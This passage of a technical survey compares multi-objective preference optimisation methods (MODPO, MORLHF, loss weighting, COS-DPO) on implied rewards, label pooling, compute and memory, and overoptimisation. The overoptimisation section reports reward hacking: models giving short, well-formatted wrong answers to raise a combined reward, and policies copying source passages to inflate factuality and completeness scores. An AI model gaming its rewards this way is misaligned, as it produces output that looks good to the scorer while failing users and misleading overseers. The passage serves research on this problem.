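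An explicit reward model trained on preference pairs has the same gap in principle, since its loss also ignores f(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Its scores may still be comparable across prompts because of how the network generalises, but training does not ensure this. Scores learned from absolute judgments are comparable across prompts, such as those from the factuality model that Zhou and colleagues borrowed, which was trained on marked errors.

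### The combined reward behind each method

The implicit reward of an ideally trained MODPO policy with correct margin models is the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, up to a function of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also show that, for any fixed function g(x, y), every class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β log(π / π₀) − g(x, y). MODPO can therefore subtract the margin and still fit any Bradley-Terry preferences on the objective it learns from pairs.

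Policies trained separately on each objective can give the same sum without any reward model. Suppose that π₁ to πₙ are the optimal policies for rewards r₁ to rₙ, with the same β and reference model. Multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives

π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y|x)^wₙ, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β)

This is the policy that MORLHF aims for. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the formula to generate text. At each step they combine the policies' predictions and take the token with the highest combined probability, which only approximates choosing a whole response. On an assistant task with three equally weighted objectives, this gave a total reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging. They also show that averaging parameters cannot always produce the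 optimal policy, so there is no general formula for the combined reward of a DPO soup.

Loss weighting implies a different reward. Take two responses, A and B, that annotators have compared many times on every objective. Let dᵢ be the amount by which A's reward exceeds B's on objective i, so that annotators choose A on that objective with probability σ(dᵢ). Let h be the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for A and B. The expected loss is

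−Σ wᵢ [σ(dᵢ) log σ(h) + (1 − σ(dᵢ)) log(1 − σ(h))]

The same h appears in every term, so the objectives affect the loss only through the average p = Σ wᵢσ(dᵢ). The derivative with respect to h is σ(h) − p, and it is zero when

h = logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

MORLHF and MODPO would instead give h = Σ wᵢdᵢ, which can have the opposite sign to the loss-weighted result. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and response A leads B by 6 on the first objective and trails by 2 on the second. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which favours A. Annotators choose A 99.8% of the time on the first objective and 11.9% on the second. The weighted average of these rates is 47.1%, and its logit is −0.12, which favours B. If β is 0.5 and A and B are the only responses and equally likely under the reference model, an ideal MODPO policy produces A 92% of the time, and a loss-weighted policy produces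 it 44% of the time.

The size of a clear lead barely affects loss weighting, so no lead on the first objective would make it favour A at these weights. For small differences the two rules give nearly the same result, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero. With leads of 0.6 and −0.2, for example, the weighted sum is 0.12 and loss weighting gives 0.11. As differences grow, loss weighting becomes a weighted vote among the objectives.

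Real datasets often have just one label per objective for each pair. When the two labels on a pair conflict, the loss is lowest at h = logit(0.4) = −0.41, whatever the true differences are. The policy can learn how strong a preference is only from similar pairs on which annotators disagreed. A rule that always picks the shorter summary, as in RACO's conciseness task, produces no such disagreement, so neither the policy nor an explicit reward model could learn from its labels how much shorter a summary needs to be.

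Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to critical points of the same weighted loss. In the two-response example, that loss has a single critical point in h, so RACO would also end with B ahead by 0.12. The reward implied by MOPO, which sets minimum win rates for secondary objectives, is a weighted sum of win rates.

| Method | Implied lead of A over B under ideal training | Value in the example |
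|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, MODPO, or combining the predictions of single-objective policies | Σ wᵢdᵢ | 1.2 |
| Loss weighting and RACO | logit(Σ wᵢσ(dᵢ)) | −0.12 |
| MOPO | Weighted sum of differences in win rates | Depends on the minimum win rates |
| DPO soups | No general formula | Not determined |

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

When the objectives' labels cover the same pairs, loss weighting gives the same result as plain DPO on one pooled dataset, in which 40% of the labels concern the first objective, 60% concern the second, and nobody has recorded which is which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this situation. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not an input to the trained model, such as the annotator's identity or the objective the annotator had in mind.

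Suppose a third response, C, lies exactly halfway between A and B on both objectives, so that A leads C by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other, and C leads and trails B by the same amounts. In the pooled labels, A beats C 54.2% of the time, C beats B 54.2% of the time, and B beats A 52.9% of the time. These preferences are circular, even though each objective has a consistent reward and the weighted sum ranks the responses A, C, B. No implicit reward can reproduce circular preferences, so DPO can only approximate them. If all three pairs are equally common in the dataset, the best-fitting reward is 0.03 higher for A than for B. If nearly all the data compares A with B directly, it is 0.12 higher for B.

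Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly, such a compromise ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. In this example, the Borda count is 50.6% for A, 50.0% for C and 49.4% for B. This ranking is guaranteed to match the ranking by average reward if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Helpfulness and harmlessness do not meet that condition, because whatever makes a dangerous answer helpful usually also makes it harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

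Researchers tested pooling on a public dataset in which half the labels concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained explicit reward models and scored them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. Any compromise between the objectives would probably give a rate between the other two, so the pooled model's rate does not show how much harm the Borda count itself does, but it does show that pooling affects explicit reward models as well. MORLHF avoids the problem because it uses separate reward models.

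Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and examine how much the ranking depends on which responses people compared. They estimated rewards from 1,519 opinion survey questions and varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. For 20% of the questions, at least one of these changes altered the Borda ranking. More data would not prevent this, because their calculation already assumed unlimited data.

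Loss weighting differs from truly anonymous data only in that the developer knows which objective each label concerns. Shirali and colleagues ask whether a direct method could use that knowledge. In their setting, several types of people, each with their own reward, label every pair, and the aim is to maximise the average reward. The mathematics is the same if the types are objectives with equal weights. They find a DPO-style loss that reaches the right policy by training only on pairs where all the labels agree. In the example, both labels favour A 11.9% of the time and both favour B 0.2% of the time. The ratio is e⁴, and 4 is the sum of the two leads, 6 and −2, so unanimous labels keep the information about strength of preference that averaging loses.

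This method leaves 88% of the labels on this pair unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss must discard every pair with a disagreement if it reaches the right policy and depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The method also needs noisy labels. If annotators never erred, a pair on which the objectives conflict would never get unanimous labels, which is one reason the simple agreement filter that Agnihotri and colleagues tested missed so much of the Pareto front. As a practical remedy, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabeling the pairs with the average, and then running DPO. This avoids reinforcement learning but requires separate reward models.

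### When direct and reward-based training part ways

The claim that DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF depends on four assumptions: the model can represent the optimal policy, the pairs cover all possible responses, annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and training finds the exact optimum. Pooled labels violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. Training rarely finds the exact optimum with either method, and a model from an unfinished DPO run still has an implicit reward, but it isn't the one that best explains the labels.

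Coverage fails in nearly every dataset. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the gap between their implicit rewards stays the same, and so does the loss. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the pair gives no information about. RLHF must also extrapolate from limited comparisons, but its reward model at least scores the responses that the policy moves towards.

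Full coverage is not enough, however, if the policy is too inflexible. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that DPO then picks the reward whose predicted choices come closest to the true ones, among the rewards the policy can express, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1 respectively. θ starts at 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

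Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and the worst response, and the middling one wins 73% of them. DPO matches this rate by raising θ, the only way to make the middling response more likely than the worst. With β at 5, θ ends at 0.2, which also lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 27%, and the average reward falls to 0.94. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward would instead lower θ to about −0.11 and raise the average to 1.04. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most comparisons had been between the best and the middling response. More labels or better annotators would not fix the problem, because the example already assumes unlimited data and only the noise that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

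RLHF avoids the error because θ mainly moves probability between the best and the middling response. To a first approximation, the worst response's reward has no effect on the best choice of θ. For an inflexible policy, then, rewards can be equivalent even when they differ by more than a function of the prompt, but DPO still optimizes for differences that should not matter. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty limits how much of the rest they absorb. In their experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO and to 27.1% with DPO.

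It is unclear how far this explains DPO's behaviour in large language models. The analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. A model with billions of parameters can also usually fit all the pairs in its training set, so the inflexibility would have to appear in how it generalises. AuxDPO's extra numbers might help for another reason, such as absorbing errors from mislabelled pairs.

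Reward models can also be too inflexible. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under unlimited data and exact training. If both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough, the two methods perform equally well. If only the reward model is flexible enough, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and DPO cannot always close the gap, even if it collects new pairs from its current policy during training. If only the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better, because it fits the preferences directly, while a reward model that cannot express the true reward may lead RLHF to a worse policy. If neither is flexible enough, the outcome depends on which of the two learned rewards is better.

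Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) were consistent with this. Shi, Song and colleagues treated a published harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, it did better than the version of DPO that collects new pairs. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better.

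It is harder to say which case is typical in practice, but a policy does have the harder task. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The policy's target for that token depends on many more, because it includes the value of what may follow. With n comparisons, the best estimator of the reward has an error of order k log d / n, while DPO's is at least of order d / n once n is large. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. However, the best estimator requires a lot of computation, and the guarantee for a less demanding one is too weak to establish an advantage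 at the dataset sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies.

### When a reward model would mislead too

In the circle of A, C and B, the weighted sum gave the right ranking because the preferences on each objective followed a consistent reward. Suppose instead that the same percentages came from one group of people judging which response is better overall. Their choices would then not follow from any score. An explicit reward model trained on all three pairs would put A slightly ahead, and one trained mostly on comparisons of A with B would put B ahead. RLHF would then optimise whichever ranking the data collection had produced. DPO would do the same, since it also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and so would MORLHF or MODPO if any single objective had labels of this kind.

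Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with the margins by which responses beat one another, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With the percentages above and no KL penalty, that policy produces A and B 37% of the time each and C 26%. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare Nash learning with RLHF and DPO for a population whose members each follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own preferences. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Their results depend on b, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When b is large, Nash learning has a distortion of about b/2, and no method can do better if each person supplies one comparison. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about b without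 a limit on KL divergence, and with a limit it can grow exponentially in b. These are worst cases, so they are a limited guide to results on a typical dataset.

Adding scores together can be misleading even when they are consistent, because a Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably annotators tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose one summary is a few words shorter than another but contains a subtle factual error. The shorter summary wins 99% of comparisons on brevity, a score lead of 4.6, but only 70% of annotators notice the error when asked about accuracy, so the correct summary leads there by 0.85. Under a weighted sum, accuracy needs a weight above 0.84 for the correct summary to win. Under loss weighting it needs a weight above 0.71, because the sigmoid limits how much an obvious but trivial difference can count.

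## Compute and memory saved

Direct methods save most of their training time by dropping reinforcement learning, because the policy no longer has to generate responses during training. Dropping the reward models also saves the compute needed to train them. With three objectives and full-size models, it saves half of the memory that MORLHF needs for model weights. The savings in compute and memory depend on the setup, and developers who train a new policy for every weight vector can lose much of these savings.

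### Sources of the savings

Loss weighting and RACO need no reward models, so developers avoid training one for each objective. With MODPO, they avoid training only one. Developers save this compute only once, since a reward model can be reused in any number of later runs.

Direct methods make the other savings in every run by training on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates each response one token at a time, with a forward pass through the network for each token. Training on an existing response takes one forward pass for all its tokens together, then a backward pass to compute the gradient. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, responses could run to 128 tokens in the safety task and 400 in question answering, so generating one could take that many sequential passes. Direct methods also don't need a critic.

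Fixed responses also reduce the compute needed for scoring. The reference model's probabilities and the margin scores for each response in the dataset never change, so developers can compute them once and store them. The published MODPO loss function takes both as plain numbers, so neither model has to be in memory during training. The safety task had about 8,000 training pairs, which gives the margin model about 16,000 responses to score, and developers can reuse those scores for every weight vector. If PPO generates one response per training example in each of three epochs, six weight vectors produce about 144,000 new responses, which both reward models have to score.

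A rough count suggests that MODPO and PPO need similar amounts of arithmetic per example, so a large difference in training time would come mainly from PPO generating responses token by token, which uses a GPU inefficiently. The count assumes that all models are the same size and that a forward pass over a whole response takes one unit of compute and a backward pass two, a common approximation for full training. With two objectives, MODPO uses three units per response for the policy, one for the reference model and one for the margin model, or 10 units for a pair of responses. PPO handles one response per example and also uses 10 units: one to generate the response, one for the reference model, two for the reward models, three for the policy and three for the critic.

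### Measured training times

Zhou and colleagues timed both methods on 7-billion-parameter models using A100 GPUs. They used LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The table gives the training time for each model in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour).

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.45 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.62 |

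Reward models probably explain little of this gap. With two objectives, MODPO used one scorer and MORLHF used two. In question answering, the downloaded reward models were built on Longformer, a much smaller network than the policy, yet the ratio was no lower. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues trained for MORLHF were linear layers on top of the starting model's representations. If the starting model stayed frozen, a single pass through it could supply both safety scores, so most of the extra time must have gone into reinforcement learning. The measurements come from a 2023 paper, and specialised software for generating text, such as the vLLM library that Chen and colleagues used to write their test summaries, would probably narrow the gap.

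These figures exclude the training of the margin models. Zhou and colleagues treat that training as shared across all weight vectors, and in question answering they avoided it by downloading the models. Liu and colleagues also used a published reward model, ArmoRM, when they ran MODPO as a baseline. In the safety task, however, the margin model was a policy trained with DPO, which should take about as long as a MODPO run. A developer who wants only one model at an intermediate weighting would then use about 8 GPU hours instead of 4, and the advantage over MORLHF would fall from 3.45 times to 1.7 times. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the 13.8 hours include training MORLHF's reward models. If they do not, MORLHF's total would be higher, though linear layers take little compute to train.

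For a front of six weight vectors, MODPO needs 6 × 4.0 = 24 GPU hours and MORLHF needs 6 × 13.8 = 82.8. On eight GPUs, MODPO takes 3 hours and MORLHF a little over 10. MODPO's total already includes the margin model, which is also the front's model for a helpfulness weight of 0. In each question-answering experiment, training for four weight vectors takes 37.6 GPU hours with MODPO and 136 with MORLHF.

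### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. With three objectives and reward models as large as the policy, MORLHF with PPO holds six models of this size in memory, or 84 GB of weights. DPO holds two, or 28 GB. Of the 56 GB saved, 42 GB comes from dropping the reward models and 14 GB from dropping the critic. If developers compute the reference probabilities in advance, DPO needs to hold only one model.

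These totals exclude gradients, optimiser states and activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs). Full training commonly takes 16 bytes per trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser states. A model whose weights take up 14 GB therefore needs 112 GB during training. The last column of the table includes gradients and optimiser states but not activations.

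| Method, with three objectives | Models in memory | Weights only | With gradients and optimiser states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF with PPO | Policy, reference model, critic, three reward models | 84 GB | 280 GB |
| MORLHF with GRPO | Policy, reference model, three reward models | 70 GB | 168 GB |
| MODPO | Policy, reference model, two margin models | 56 GB | 154 GB |
| DPO or loss weighting | Policy, reference model | 28 GB | 126 GB |
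| MODPO, DPO or loss weighting with stored scores | Policy | 14 GB | 112 GB |

On the fuller count, DPO needs 154 GB less memory than MORLHF under PPO. The critic accounts for 112 GB of that, because PPO trains it but leaves the reward models fixed. MORLHF therefore needs 2.2 times as much memory as DPO, rather than 3 times. MODPO with stored scores needs no more memory than DPO, despite depending on two reward models. It can store the scores because training produces no new responses, so this saving also comes from dropping reinforcement learning.

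### The cost of a whole front

MODPO's compute savings over MORLHF assume that both methods train a new policy for every weight vector. One MORLHF run takes about as many GPU hours as three and a half MODPO runs, so a reinforcement learning method that covers the Pareto front in one or two runs can use a similar amount of compute to MODPO. With Rame and colleagues' parameter averaging, two runs at 13.8 GPU hours each would cover the front in 27.6 hours, close to the 24 hours for MODPO's six. Lee and colleagues' single steerable policy could take less compute than either if its one run is not much longer than an ordinary one. However, the averaged or steerable models may be worse than separately trained ones.

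The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.2, there are 6 weight vectors for two objectives, 21 for three and 126 for five. At 4.0 GPU hours per run, a full grid for five objectives would take MODPO 504 GPU hours. Zhou and colleagues used a coarser grid in their three-objective experiments, with steps of one third and ten weight vectors.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) needs only one DPO training run. At each training step, it draws random weights for the objectives and computes the DPO loss with those weights. Small networks use the weights to adjust eight trained vectors, which the model receives before the prompt.

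Ren and colleagues timed how long three direct methods took to produce 11 points on the Pareto front. They used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, LoRA, eight A100 GPUs and 83,400 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume measures the area between the front and a fixed poor result, so a larger value is better.

| Method | Training runs | Total time | Time per run | Hypervolume |
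|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 11 | 26.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.1687 |
| DPO soups | 2 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.1427 |
| COS-DPO | 1 | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.1689 |

The total times are almost exactly proportional to the number of runs. Training on random weights took no longer than training on fixed ones, and COS-DPO matched the hypervolume of loss weighting in one eleventh of the time. The hypervolume depends on how well each model predicts preference labels, so it does not test the models' written responses. The comparison also has no reinforcement learning baseline.

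Covering all weights in one run does not always save this much compute. Ren and colleagues trained small models, of about 50,000 parameters each, to rank search results on five objectives. COS-DPO took 4,043 seconds, about three times as long as one loss-weighted run but much less than the 14,649 seconds for all eleven loss-weighted runs. MODPO was the slowest method at 27,060 seconds. It trained five single-objective models before the eleven weighted ones, and each weighted run appears to have taken about 43% longer than a loss-weighted run, possibly because the single-objective models had to supply margin scores during training. These proportions may not carry over to large language models. In a separate test on GPT-2, Ren and colleagues found MODPO's training unstable when the weight on the objective learned from pairs was close to zero, and failed runs add to the compute needed to produce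 a front.

They also show how to change β without another run. If a policy π is optimal for β, the optimal policy for c times β satisfies

log π_new(y|x) = (1 − 1/c) log π₀(y|x) + (1/c) log π(y|x)

up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained separate safety fronts at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and this formula could in principle have replaced one of the two sets of runs. For a language model, it means running both the policy and the reference model to generate text, with the same token-by-token approximation as in combining single-objective policies. Ren and colleagues tested it on the ranking task.

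### Where the savings shrink

The memory example assumed a separate network for each role. With LoRA, all the roles can share one frozen network, with a different adapter for each role and none for the reference model. Zhou and colleagues used rank-64 adapters on the attention layers. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each adapter has about 67 million parameters and takes up 0.13 GB. MORLHF with a policy, a critic and three reward models would then need 14.7 GB, made up of 14 GB for the shared network and 0.7 GB for five adapters, while DPO would need 14.1 GB. The difference in weights almost disappears, and the optimiser states are also small because only the adapters are trained. MORLHF still takes longer, because the policy has to generate responses and every role needs its own pass. Zhou and colleagues measured their 3.45-fold gap with LoRA. Sharing one network also requires all the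 reward models to come from the same starting model, which rules out most published ones.

Smaller reward models also save memory. Three reward models of half a billion parameters each take up 3 GB instead of 42 GB. Combined with GRPO, they reduce MORLHF's weights to 31 GB, compared with 28 GB for DPO. MORLHF with GRPO still takes longer than DPO because GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt.

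Some direct methods need extra compute and memory. At every step, RACO computes a separate gradient for each objective, whereas loss weighting needs only the gradient of the combined loss. If the objectives' labels cover the same responses, RACO can share the forward pass but not the backward passes. By the earlier count, the policy's compute per response then rises from three units to five with two objectives and to seven with three. In full training of a 7-billion-parameter model, three gradients at two bytes per parameter take up 42 GB, as much as the three reward models in the memory example and 28 GB more than loss weighting needs. With rank-64 adapters, each gradient takes up only 0.13 GB. Chen and colleagues trained all the parameters of their models on eight H200 GPUs but report no training times.

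AMoPO doesn't keep a reference model in memory, but it uses more computation on the policy. Its prompts differ by objective, so the policy processes every response once per objective. With three objectives, that takes nine units of computation per response. DPO with stored reference probabilities takes three and also keeps only one model in memory. Memory is therefore a weak reason to prefer AMoPO, though Liu and colleagues also found that putting the reference model back into AMoPO's loss made results worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 58.5% to 43.4%.

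## Overoptimisation without a reward model

A reward model only approximates human judgement. If training pushes a policy far enough towards high scores, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Direct methods remove one cause of this problem by eliminating most or all of the reward models, but policies trained with DPO also deteriorate, sometimes before training has used half of the pairs.

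### Overoptimisation against one reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without paying for human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead of annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

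The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A larger b makes the peak earlier and lower. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

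Larger proxy reward models and more data both gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

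They found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, a KL divergence of at most K, and a share p of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

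s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once the divergence reaches about log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. This divergence is 7.6 for 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000) and 14.5 for a million, so a thousand times more data raises the limit on the gain by only 38%. The proof allows the policy to use the comparisons in any way, so within this theoretical model the limit also applies to direct methods. Real networks can do better than the theoretical model allows because they generalise from the responses in the data to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but all the experiments used explicit reward models.

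### What several reward models add

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations under two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking. An average of other text-quality metrics stood in for human judgement. Optimising either reward alone raised this average at first and then lowered it. They also fitted a surface to all the runs, and the average peaked at a different pair of reward scores from the two peaks found separately. The rewards are correlated, so how far a developer can safely optimise one depends on the other.

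Their remedy raises each reward to its level at that joint peak and holds it there, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the reference model. It beat PPO with tuned fixed weights and remained stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Finding the targets requires some access to the true measure of quality. The experiments used a small model graded by automatic metrics, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

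Since 2025, researchers have also found failures caused by adding together rewards that are each accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which left few correct answers in each group for training to reinforce.

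Training with fixed weights cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while a method that moves weight towards lagging rewards during training raised it to 60.7%. Fixed weights do not always lower accuracy, since that of DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. It is also debatable whether the Qwen model exploited anything. On the plain average of accuracy, format and length, fixed weights scored 75.4 and the adaptive method 66.8, so the fixed-weight model did better on the equally weighted objective. The developers wanted correctness to come first, but equal weights gave it no priority over format and length.

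Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show why training tends to favour the easier reward over the harder one. Suppose that answers produced by careful reasoning are correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while guesses are correct 10% of the time and always short. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, reasoning earns 1.01 on average and guessing earns 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised, noise-free version of GRPO then converges to guessing from any starting policy. In their experiments, a lower weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. Their remedy gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. On Qwen3-4B, at least one of four attempts was right 58.1% of the time with this rule and 22.0% with a plain sum of the rewards.

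Rescaling the rewards is less reliable. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO favours the rewards whose scores vary most, so a translation model improved readability but neglected faithfulness to the original. Scaling the rewards to equal variance helped on that task, but Li and colleagues found that the same method collapses in their setting.

Using more rewards can also make exploitation harder. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a poor response is less likely to score well on several attributes at once than on a single overall rating. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that using several rewards delayed shortcuts and made them milder, but they still returned with long training. An extra reward seems to help if exploiting the other rewards would lower it, and to do harm if the policy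 can get it without doing the main task.

MODPO optimises the same weighted sum as MORLHF, so badly chosen weights affect it too. For example, the question-answering policies copied source passages when overall quality had a low weight. Zhou and colleagues publish copied answers from both the factuality and the completeness experiments. They noticed that copying raises both scores at once, which would have reduced a three-objective experiment to two, so in a second version they replaced completeness with human preferences. The margin models score only answers in the dataset, so the policies probably extrapolated from answers that stayed close to the source. Removing reinforcement learning therefore did not prevent a policy from exploiting the reward models that remained.

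### Whether plain DPO has anything to exploit

The argument for immunity to overoptimisation is stronger for DPO and loss weighting, because their losses contain no reward model. In RLHF, training reinforces any new response that the reward model overrates. DPO generates no responses during training, so it has no new ones to reinforce in this way.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether quality declines anyway. (Rafailov was also the first author of the original DPO paper.) They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each size they tried seven values of β and three losses, all functions of h, the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's:

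| Method | Loss | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(h) | Always lowers the loss, by less and less |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (h − 1)² | Raises the loss once h exceeds 1 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − h) | Makes no difference once h exceeds 1 |

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. With low values of β, which allow a large divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only 25% of the data. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

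A win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. But the rise and fall recurred across losses and model sizes, and appeared again when Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a dialogue dataset with DPO and SLiC. They did not test models above 7 billion parameters. Later results also come mainly from small models, including those in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which describes these humped curves as common in direct methods.

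Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b × log d), also fitted these results, with the win rate judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

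Length explains only part of the decline. Annotators tend to prefer longer summaries, and DPO amplifies this preference. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the variation in log(π/π₀) in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model, which suggests that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. A length penalty did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies were probably exploiting other features too.

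The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was almost unrelated to summary quality. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss did not predict quality any better. The probability of the preferred responses fell during training, but quality still rose for a while, so this fall does not by itself mean that training has gone too far.

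### How finite pairs leave the policy undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in each recorded pair, so a policy can make both responses less likely and shift the probability to other responses without raising the loss. RLHF penalises this shift because its KL penalty is computed on responses sampled from the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset has two labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A, and C never appears. Suppose that the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The average loss is

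−½ log σ(h) − ½ log σ(−h)

where h is now A's implicit reward minus B's. It is lowest at h = 0, which holds whenever A and B are equally likely, whatever the probability of C.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model | Average −log π of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.10 |
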